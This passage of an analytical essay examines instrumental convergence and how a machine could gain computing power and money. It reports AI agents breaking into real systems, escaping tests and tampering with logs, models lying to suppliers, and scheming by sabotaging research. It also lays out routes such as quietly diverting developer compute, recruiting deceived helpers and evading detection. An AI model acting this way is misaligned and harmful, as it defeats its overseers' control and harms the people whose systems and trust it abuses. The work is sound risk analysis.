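3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, so it has reason to make its preferences consistent. It then acts as if maximising a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number according to how desirable it is.
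4. If it later maximised a different function, it would do badly by the present one, so it has reason to protect the function from change.
5. It accomplishes nothing once somebody has switched it off, so it has reason to prevent that.
6. More space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, so it has reason to acquire them.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot that values only winning chess games against good players. The robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors, so it would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. Nothing in its utility function counts against theft, or even against killing the engineer who comes to unplug it.

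Most of the argument depends on that last point. A robot that also cared greatly about people's lives and property would find a faster computer just as useful, but it would have a strong reason not to steal one. Omohundro agrees, and recommends building machines with cooperative goals and subjecting them to something like a legal system. His argument is therefore a warning about machines whose goals leave out most of what people care about, but it doesn't show how likely developers are to build them.

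### Bostrom's instrumental convergence

Bostrom developed the same idea but disliked the word "drive". Most people fill in their tax returns, he observes, and nobody would say that they have a drive to do it. His instrumental convergence thesis can be set out in four premises:

1. An agent has a final goal that it can still advance in the future.
2. Some things raise the chance of achieving almost any such goal, in a wide range of situations.
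3. A sufficiently intelligent agent recognises this.
4. It acts accordingly, unless it has a stronger reason not to.

It follows that many intelligent agents with very different final goals would seek the same things. Bostrom discusses five: survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He leaves the fourth premise mostly implicit, moving from the claim that these things would be useful to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them.

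Bostrom's basic resources are matter, energy, space and time, much like those on Omohundro's list. Neither list includes money, which an agent can use only while other people own what it needs and are willing to sell. Omohundro does mention that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products.

### A theorem prover that needs more computers

Bales and colleagues illustrate the thesis with an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs.

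Suppose a machine's only goal is to prove one theorem within a month. One computer has a 50 per cent chance of finding a proof in that time, and each additional computer searches independently with the same chance. Two computers have a 75 per cent chance between them, three have 87.5 per cent, and ten have 99.9 per cent. The machine therefore has a reason to get more computers, even though having computers is not part of its goal.

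The machine could get from 50 to 75 per cent in several ways. It could ask its owner for a second computer, rent one if it had any money, or take over somebody else's. It could also find a way to search twice as fast, which would help exactly as much as a second computer. Only renting takes money, so a machine without any would still have the other options.

### When a useful resource is not worth seeking

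The theorem prover would benefit from a second computer, but that does not mean it would take one. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to the claim that if more resources help you play better chess, you should try to get more. This is good advice only if the resources are worth more than what you give up trying to get them.

Suppose the machine can get more computers only by taking them without permission. Each time it takes one, the owner might notice and shut the machine down before it finds a proof. It should take another only if the improved chance of finding a proof outweighs that risk.

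| Risk of shutdown for each extra computer | Computers it would use in total | Overall chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| none | no limit | approaches 100% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 99% |
| 1% | 6 | 94% |
| 5% | 4 | 80% |
| 20% | 2 | 60% |
| more than a third | 1 | 50% |

The final goal is the same in every row. A machine that cares only about its theorem would leave other people's computers alone if the risk were high enough. But the risk depends partly on the machine's abilities. If it became better at avoiding detection, it would move up the table and might start taking computers, even though its goal had not changed. Good behaviour from a weak machine is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one with the same goal would behave.

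Bostrom accepts that acquiring resources is not always worthwhile. Agents that have no easy way to acquire them, or that have equally powerful rivals, may do better to leave them alone. He says the same of intelligence, since an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more of its own. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain.

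Bostrom argues that a machine with a modest goal could still want more resources. His example is an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as doing so has no downside and no other action would serve its goal better.

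This is the top row of the table, the only one without a limit. Even a risk of one in a thousand stops the theorem prover at nine computers. Bostrom's reply is correct if resources are free, and he argues that they would become almost free to a machine that could send self-copying probes into space. His reply is much less convincing for a machine that has to take chips from a guarded data centre.

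A few goals rule out acquiring resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Few customers would want a machine with only that goal, but a developer could combine a limit on resources with a more useful goal. The difficulty would be making the limit one of the machine's own goals, so that it doesn't look for ways around it.

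Bales and colleagues also report a broader objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He argues that whether resources would be useful for most possible goals matters less than which goals future systems will actually have, and that people's intentions and training methods will narrow these down. The point is sound, and it also applies to critics of the idea that most goals would lead machines to seek resources. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow found only some of the supposedly convergent goals plausible, but he assumed that a machine's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Developers choose goals for commercial reasons, and money and computing power are plainly useful for many of the jobs they would most like to automate, such as running a business. Goertzel's objection therefore leaves open whether real systems would seek resources more or less often than systems with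 random goals.

### Do trained systems pursue goals consistently?

Omohundro's third step, from inconsistent preferences to a utility function, is open to doubt. He imagines somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip and ending up no better off. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, and Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to remove even those that nobody has exploited yet.

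Removing a flaw is worthwhile only if the flaw does enough harm. Bostrom makes this point about inconsistent beliefs, which a clever bookmaker could exploit by offering a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Inconsistency does little harm to an agent that never meets such a bookmaker or never bets. Bales and colleagues add that Bales, in other work, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have questioned whether an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. The argument suggests that advanced machines have some reason to become more consistent, but it doesn't show that systems trained on large amounts of data already behave like the chess robot.

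The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more practical argument. Systems that pursue goals are useful for complicated tasks, so developers may build them deliberately, or training may produce them by accident. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI without goals of this kind is both possible and desirable. He may be right that it is possible, but developers have been moving in the direction Carlsmith describes. They now sell agents that work towards an assigned result for hours, changing their plans as they go.

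An agent of this kind has a goal for the length of its task, which may differ from the one its developers intended. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In *reward misspecification*, training rewards the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right, but the system learns a goal that matches it only in training. Another system learned to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and collected shields for protection. It kept collecting them when researchers put it in a world without monsters.

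Collecting the shields is a small example of resource-seeking that instrumental convergence doesn't explain. A careful planner would have stopped once the shields were useless, but this system continued out of a habit it had learned when they were useful. A trained machine might therefore accumulate resources without calculating that they would help.

### Why a selfish machine might not build its successor

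Good wrote that a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself" by designing a better one, so he suggested letting it improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

Bostrom argues that software agents, which can copy themselves or change bodies, may have little reason to preserve any particular version of themselves. A machine that cares more about its final goal than its survival would make way for a better successor with the same goal, but it would need to know that the successor had that goal. Its human developers face the same problem of control. The legal scholar Peter Salib, whose argument Bales and colleagues summarise, concludes that AI systems may regard self-improvement as a risk to avoid. Omohundro similarly expects a system to trust its own commitment to its goals more than that of its copies.

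A machine should accept more risk when it could gain more. Suppose a successor would achieve three times as much of the machine's goal as the machine could itself if it shared that goal, and none of it otherwise. Building the successor is then worth the risk if the chance that it shares the goal is above one third. A machine that put the chance at 90 per cent would go ahead, and its successor might make the same decision. If the chance were 90 per cent at every step, the original goal would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten generations (0.9^10). An intelligence explosion could therefore end with machines pursuing a goal that neither people nor the first machine wanted, even if each machine had acted sensibly.

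A machine with a modest goal should be much more cautious about handing over to a successor. If the theorem prover already had a 95 per cent chance of success, even a perfect successor could add only five percentage points. It should refuse any successor less than 95 per cent likely to share its goal.

Good's solution avoids replacement, but a machine that rewrites itself can still change its own goal by mistake. Adding more computers of the same kind is probably safer than redesigning the software. A machine trying to avoid that mistake might therefore prefer to add hardware, which would make it more dependent on chips and electricity, and on whatever it had to do to get them.

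Estimates of the self-improvement loop's strength assume that the AIs doing the research do the work they are given. Machines with goals of their own might instead work slowly, sabotage the research, or try to pass their goals on to the next model, so the fifth step of the argument could weaken the third. Chalmers lists lack of inclination among the things that might prevent an explosion, but Bales and colleagues expect reluctance and deliberate bans to be local and temporary, because companies and armed forces compete. That seems right for reluctant people, but it would apply to reluctant machines only if developers could train the reluctance out of them or use other machines instead.

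### Reckless work on assigned tasks

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Each happened during an exercise where a model had to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

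Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. The model read that someone at the fictional company would install a certain software package, and planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an account to publish there, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

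This is very close to the pattern that Omohundro described. The model's assigned goal led to a chain of instrumental goals, including getting money, and when it could not get any, it found a substitute. Lack of money delayed the attack but did not stop it. The search for a phone number, including the brief attempt to find money, took about 260 of the model's 1,881 actions.

The incidents are not evidence of independent goals. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight, and some models tried to stop the task. In later tests, Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with changes. When told outright that the server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded its package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder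 to attack only the systems named in the task made the model stop 90 per cent of the time if given immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent if given three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model carries on because it has already started. A machine with a settled goal of its own would have had little reason to obey the reminder.

The model's handling of less explicit evidence is more worrying. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only about 1 per cent that way. At one point in the replays, the model said the target might be real in about 11 per cent of cases. Stronger evidence raised this to 88 per cent without clearly changing what the model did. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning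 and recklessness. A system can evidently cause serious harm and look for money while pursuing only the task it was given.

Anthropic assessed its own models and relied heavily on their written reasoning, which may leave out some of what influenced them. METR has agreed to investigate independently. The exercises were also a poor test for long-term goals, because each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours and gave the model one task to finish. And the assessment does not cover a separate incident with Mythos 5, in which British government testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

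In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by breaking its rules, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were still willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time, but only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

### Training for a high score

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) adds that they were looking for information that would let them beat the test without solving its problems as intended, and that they interfered with logs. Unlike Mythos 5, which had been trying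 to complete its exercise, these agents pursued a good result without doing the work it was supposed to measure.

Paul Christiano thinks that ordinary training produces this behaviour. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures he gave in Toronto in November. Developers reward a model for high scores because they cannot directly measure whether it did what they wanted. If cheating earns a higher score than honest work, training strengthens cheating. Penalising the cheating that developers detect sometimes teaches the model to cheat more cleverly. Fakti reports his view that this leads the model to treat restrictions, and the people who impose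 them, as obstacles.

Unlike the orthogonality thesis, this account gives a reason to expect unintended goals in the systems that companies build. Spider's Web notes that the machine would need only a goal, not hatred of people. But a machine whose goal was a high score might not need many resources. Omohundro had considered a chess robot that valued the number in its record of games won. It could increase that number without playing. If it also cared about keeping the number high, it would have reason to stop people from resetting the number, and computing power, money and control over its surroundings could help it do that.

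Rewarding a model for high scores doesn't necessarily give it a lasting desire for them. A model could score well in training because it aims to help, because it aims for the score, or because it has picked up habits that usually work. Cheating is evidence against the first explanation but is consistent with the other two. The difference matters because a model with a bad habit may stop when its task ends, while a model that cares about its future scores has a reason to gain control over whoever awards them. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by testing whether a model gives up reward on its present task to protect its scores on later ones.

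Christiano and Wiblin say that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. They say the main things missing were the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles to overcome. Both would require the kind of goals described in the fifth step, so the attack is much better evidence that AI agents can organise a break-in than that they have a motive to seize power.

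Christiano nevertheless sees a "high risk" of a takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He would put the chance at about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he hopes they will be more careful. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. He calls all such figures subjective. His experience is a good reason to take the warning seriously, and Christiano and Wiblin say that models already lie to people and manipulate them to get high scores. But the forecast depends on models also trying to take lasting control, which did not happen even in the attack on Hugging Face.

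## How a machine could get computing power and money

The last step of the argument is that the machine obtains what it needs to pursue its goals. In forum debates of the early 2010s, including discussions of posts such as *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, an informal critique on LessWrong, critics doubted that a machine could even begin to do this, since it would need resources to acquire more. They argued that a program that owns nothing can't buy the computers that would make it capable enough to get rich, so it will never have more unless it can get far with what it has at the start.

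An AI starts out on its developer's hardware, which is some of the most expensive equipment in the world. This is the usual reply to the objection that an AI would need resources to acquire resources. Every new company has the same problem, and its founders get round it with savings or other people's money. But an AI can run on this hardware without controlling it, just as a bank clerk can handle large sums every day without being free to spend them.

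### How many copies the hardware could run

Karnofsky estimates on Cold Takes that the first developer of human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it, using figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. He assumes that AI able to do any job a person could do remotely arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel.

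Training doesn't use up the chips, so the developer could keep running copies of the trained model on them for more than a year. If training took 100 days, the chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once for as long as somebody paid for electricity.

Today's models use much less computing power. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, or one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that running GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word). A person's eight-hour working day is equivalent to about 240,000 tokens if one counts the words people think in that time, or 800,000 to 8 million if one counts what GPT-5 writes to complete programming tasks that take a person that long.

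| | Karnofsky's assumptions | Today, lowest running cost | Today, highest running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations to train the model | 10^30 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Operations for eight hours of human work | 2.9 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 4.8 × 10^18 |
| Workers for a year, at eight hours a day | 950 million | 57 million | 285,000 |

(Karnofsky's 300 million copies become 950 million workers here because a copy can work three eight-hour shifts a day.)

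Training runs have also become a poor guide to how much hardware a developer has, because the final run can use only a small part of its compute. A developer that learns to train more efficiently still has all its chips, but the number of copies estimated from its training run would fall.

Counting the chips avoids this problem. Epoch AI estimated that around September 2025, OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip. That was enough to run about 7 million digital workers, though the estimate ranges from 400,000 to 300 million. By the end of the year, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s for all purposes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If it had used all of them to run digital workers, the central estimate would rise to about 25 million.

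*Counting AGIs* quotes Davidson's estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it, and that the figure would rise to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. He reasoned that a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data takes a hundred times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run. Reasoning models have weakened this effect because they write far more tokens for each task.

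A count based on operations alone can still be badly wrong, since an agent working on a long task also needs a lot of fast memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on Epoch AI's chip data, reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. In a test with one real model, Nvidia's GB300 system produced about half the predicted output. An October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* starts from memory instead and finds that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the best models, or billions using efficient open ones. A developer with a tenth of that memory could run about 3 to 17 million agents on the best models.

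These estimates suggest that a leading developer could run millions of AI workers today, though probably not hundreds of millions. The figures apply only to tasks that AI can already do, and millions of copies may get in each other's way. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that progress may depend on how well one can divide research among many AI workers and combine the results. Even so, the critics are wrong to picture a machine that starts with almost nothing.

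### Using the developer's computers

While an AI does its assigned work, its owner pays for the chips and electricity. If the AI had goals of its own, it could divert some of its computing time to them without needing any money. On chips that can run 7 million AI workers, 0.1 per cent of the capacity would be enough for 7,000. By Epoch AI's rough count, the leading AI laboratories together employ about 10,000 people.

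This route works only if nobody notices. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that appear to be working hard for a company while using its servers for their own plans. But a company short of chips has a strong commercial reason to find out where its computing time goes, whether or not it worries about AI takeover. It can also switch the machines off or give them to a newer model. The hardware is in a few buildings, which makes this easier.

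Karnofsky speculates that a large population of AIs would find some way to protect itself from shutdown, probably by acquiring property and servers that its developer doesn't control. This would explain why a machine with access to millions of chips might still want money. It could rent far fewer computers, but its developer couldn't turn them off.

A machine would have plenty of computers to rent. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, and the total was probably under half even with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. Karnofsky argues that if people limited human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers out of caution, a single system that escaped would find a great deal of hardware with few other AIs competing for it. In late 2026, though, most of that hardware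 is busy and expensive.

### Earning money

AI systems already earn a great deal of money, but it goes to their owners. Anthropic, for example, makes most of its money by selling Claude's work. A machine earning for itself would have to find customers, have somewhere to receive payment and cover its own computing costs.

The last of these looks easy at first. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 can do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Suppose a copy spends $5 on computing power for each task and charges $15. The income from each task then buys computing power for three more, and with enough customers the operation could triple repeatedly. This would answer the start-up objection, since a machine could start with enough money for one task and eventually pay for millions.

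Competition would limit the machine's profits. If customers can buy the same work from the developer for $6, few will pay an unknown seller $15. To make a large profit, the machine would have to be better than any model on the market, or get its computing power without paying for it. An advantage in quality wouldn't last long, because the price of any given level of AI performance falls quickly.

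In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, another LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggested that an AI could build up its resources slowly and legally through a very successful business. The commenter imagined a Google whose founders had first built an AI, which then invented the search engine for them. Others asked how such a company would get past competition law, and whether an AI chief executive would be in control. One of them wrote that it could negotiate a merger but couldn't hire scientists and tell them to make nerve gas. This is a good argument that a company couldn't openly prepare an attack, but a much weaker argument that it couldn't buy chips, since hardly anyone would find that suspicious.

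The larger legal obstacle is that an AI is not a legal person. Banks have to check who their customers are, and employees, landlords and tax authorities need somebody they can hold responsible. A human or a company run by humans can fill that role, but would then legally own the money.

### Shops run by AI

Experiments on whether AI can earn money have mostly had it run small shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran one in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and acted as its wholesaler.

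Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Anthropic attributed many of these mistakes to poor tools and to Claude's training as a helpful assistant.

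Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second attempt with newer models, better software and a rule that Claudius must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Claudius still couldn't make purchases without a human. It was ready to sign an onion contract of a kind banned by a 1958 American law, and it offered an employee a security job below California's minimum wage. Anthropic added an AI "chief executive" to impose discipline, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

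Claudius did worse with less friendly customers. Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving its stock away and buying a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Retail Customer Experience.

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation to compare them under the same conditions. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* explains that the agent pays a $2 daily fee and negotiates by email with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is the money left at the end. Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

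In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models compete in a vending simulation. Claude Opus 5 won with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is 22 times the usual starting money but only 18 per cent of the human estimate. The comparison with the human estimate is loose because the estimate wasn't made for a market with these rivals. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 won partly by lying to suppliers and breaking 11 agreements with its competitors. Such dishonesty is probably more profitable in a simulation than in a real business, where cheated suppliers can sue or warn others.

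Andon Labs began a real-world test in San Francisco in April 2026. It gave an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and a shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna's only instruction was to make a profit. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders wanted to find out what such an agent can't do. Luna chose the goods and the design and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits and legally employs the staff.

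Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the AI bot Luna had lost $62,000 after four months. At that rate, the rest of the money would last less than three months. One employee said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close, and had offered to send an employee money from a payment account it didn't have.

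Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports strong business in the first two weeks, which is too short to show a lasting profit. The lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers by itself, according to Fortune (2026).

Agents do better when people have agreed in advance to honour their deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold goods for the company's staff, and nobody stepped in once trading had started. Anthropic ran the market four times and had people exchange the goods from one run.

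Running a shop is a hard test for an AI in some ways, because margins are thin and much of the work is physical. An AI that fails at selling candles might still do well at programming or financial trading. Luna's model is also weaker than those behind the break-ins of 2026. But in every test people supplied the capital, the premises and the legal identity, so none showed whether an AI could get these for itself, which is where the start-up objection is strongest.

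### Gifts and human helpers

A machine could also get money, or the things money buys, by persuading people to provide them. Karnofsky suggests it might recruit helpers through deception, threats or sincere promises. It could give them valuable inventions or advice on making money. They could rent servers and property in their own names, so the machine would not need a legal identity, and the authorities might see only a group of people running an ordinary business.

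Each additional helper makes secrecy harder. Suppose each one has a 5 per cent chance of telling somebody within a year. The secret then has a 95 per cent chance of lasting the year with one helper, but only about 36 per cent with 20 (0.95^20). Helpers who don't know they are working for an AI have less to reveal, but they may still ask where the money comes from.

Some people will fund an AI openly, as Andon Labs did with Luna. Open funding removes the need for secrecy but usually brings supervision. Andon Labs reads Luna's messages to its staff and steps in when something goes wrong, so this arrangement would do little to help a machine escape human control.

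So far, agents running shops have been easy to persuade but much less able to persuade others. This may be partly because they were trained to be helpful, and a model trained to win negotiations might behave very differently.

### Theft

A machine could steal either money or computing power. Stolen money still has to pass through banks or payment services that can freeze it, and whoever sells chips or rents out servers may want to know who is paying. Stealing computing power avoids these problems because the owner of the computers unknowingly pays the bill.

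Not every computer would be useful to a machine stealing computing power, because the best models need many fast chips with a lot of memory and quick connections between them. Critics in the early forum debates argued that a hundred scattered computers would provide far less than a hundred times the power of one. The machine could run a smaller model on weaker hardware, but it would lose some of the intelligence that was supposed to make the theft possible. The most useful targets are data centres, whose owners have good reason to watch how customers use them.

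Some of those critics also expected secure software to make large-scale break-ins impossible within 10 to 15 years. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into several companies' systems, are good evidence that they were too optimistic. In its 2025 RepliBench tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that models could complete many of the separate steps in obtaining computing power but struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running. The institute found rapid improvement in later tests under controlled conditions.

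We know about the 2026 break-ins because somebody discovered them, so we can't use them to estimate how often a theft would stay hidden. Keeping stolen computers for years would also be harder for a machine than breaking in once, since every security update or unexplained electricity bill could expose it.

### Which routes need money

| Route | Does the machine need money? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
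| Developer's computers | No, the developer pays | Detection, shutdown or replacement by a newer model |
| Work and trade | Yes, unless somebody else covers the start-up and computing costs | Competition, legal identity and time |
| Gifts and helpers | No, other people provide it | Supervision, or the helpers' silence |
| Theft | Not for stolen computing power | Detection and the quality of the hardware |

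A lack of money would not stop a machine from using the computers it already runs on, which are likely to be worth far more than anything it could earn in its early years. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At that price, $1 billion buys the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, just over 1 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A machine would need money mainly to get hardware that its developer can't reach and that it can't steal.

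The longer a machine took to earn that much in secret, the more likely it would be to be discovered. Going from $10,000 to $1 billion takes about 17 doublings. If the machine's funds doubled every month and it ran a 5 per cent risk of discovery each month, it would have about a 42 per cent chance of reaching $1 billion undiscovered. If they doubled only once a year, it would need 17 years, and the monthly risk would have to fall to about 0.4 per cent to give it the same chance. Slower growth would improve its chances only if it cut the monthly risk by a larger factor than it lengthened the wait. Over 17 years, the machine would also have to compete with many generations of newer models, and people might use some of them to look for it.

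## Whether a machine would still have to trade with people

A machine that has obtained chips still needs electricity, cooling and replacement parts to keep them running, and people own nearly every business that supplies these. The owners can raise their prices or refuse to sell. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that no single system could end this dependence by outgrowing the rest of the world.

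### A company that improves its own tools

In November 2008 Hanson began a debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. The company plans to spend millions improving them and to keep the main results to itself, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade them that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

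The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools for its own work. In 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

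Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead of the rest of the world. He reasoned that if a company makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5 per cent. The other 99 per cent comes from outside, where its competitors can get it too.

But a large enough advantage would outweigh a small share. If the same company became 1,000 times as productive, its own contribution would rise from 1 unit to 1,000. With the 99 units from outside, the total would rise from 100 units to 1,099, so the company would progress about 11 times as fast. This assumes that the company's own work can replace what outsiders supply, which is possible for software but not for deliveries of chips.

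### Dependence on the whole economy

The writer Magnus Vinding makes the point about outside supplies more broadly in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He observes that even the largest technology companies are a tiny part of the world economy and depend on it entirely. He borrows an example from Naam, who wrote in 2010 that Intel already improves itself, since it designs its next chips on computers that run on its current ones, but that its growth had slowed as it got bigger. Vinding argues that a million times as many agents working on software would soon be limited by hardware production and energy, so whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can.

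AI companies are still small compared with the world economy. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is $68 billion a year, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of world output. Vinding's argument is a good reason to doubt that a machine could overtake everyone else from inside one laboratory within days. It gives less reason to expect the machine to stay weak, because a company that depends on thousands of suppliers can still be very powerful as long as they keep selling to it.

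A machine that depends on the economy may not depend on people. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, an openly speculative blog post, imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade indefinitely without human customers. The post argues that such a loop would form only by accident, because the first companies sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. But a machine with its own goals might have a reason, since the loop would supply it with robots and steel.

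### Doing without suppliers

Yudkowsky's main answer to Hanson was that a machine could take over the work of its suppliers. Yudkowsky guessed that someone with a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because the computer industry needs chip factories. Someone with a molecular factory might succeed, if the factory came with a library of designs and could build solar cells and copies of itself from the matter around it. No such factory exists. The automated mines and factories discussed earlier would be a slower way for a machine to do without suppliers.

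He thought independence could come in stages. A machine might make 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. Several countries could pass through these stages with none of them ever far ahead.

Hanson had criticised such visions in a 1999 essay on "dreams of autarky", or economic self-sufficiency. He thought people underestimated how much they now rely on one another, perhaps because our ancestors lived in small tribes that supplied nearly all their own needs. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade remain far more capable. Few people want to build a self-sufficient colony under the sea, although that would be easier than building one in space.

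This is a strong argument that self-sufficiency is inefficient, but a machine that expected its suppliers to cut it off might accept the inefficiency, as governments do when they subsidise domestic chip factories. If making its own chips cost five times as much as buying them, the machine would grow more slowly but be much harder to stop.

### Would improvements spread?

The two also disagreed about whether one AI project could keep its improvements to itself. Yudkowsky thought this would take little effort, because sharing what they had learned would be very difficult for AI systems with different designs. Hanson expected commercial AI to settle on common standards, as other technologies have, so that developers could build on each other's work. He thought most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that a few deep insights would not put one team far ahead.

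Hanson has mostly been right on this point so far. The Transformer was the kind of powerful design insight Yudkowsky had in mind, but Google's researchers published it and the whole industry adopted it. Developers can also train one model on another's answers, even when the two have different designs. However, Hanson was wrong to dismiss as "pure fantasy" the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture would produce human-level intelligence. Today's language models come much closer to that than he thought possible.

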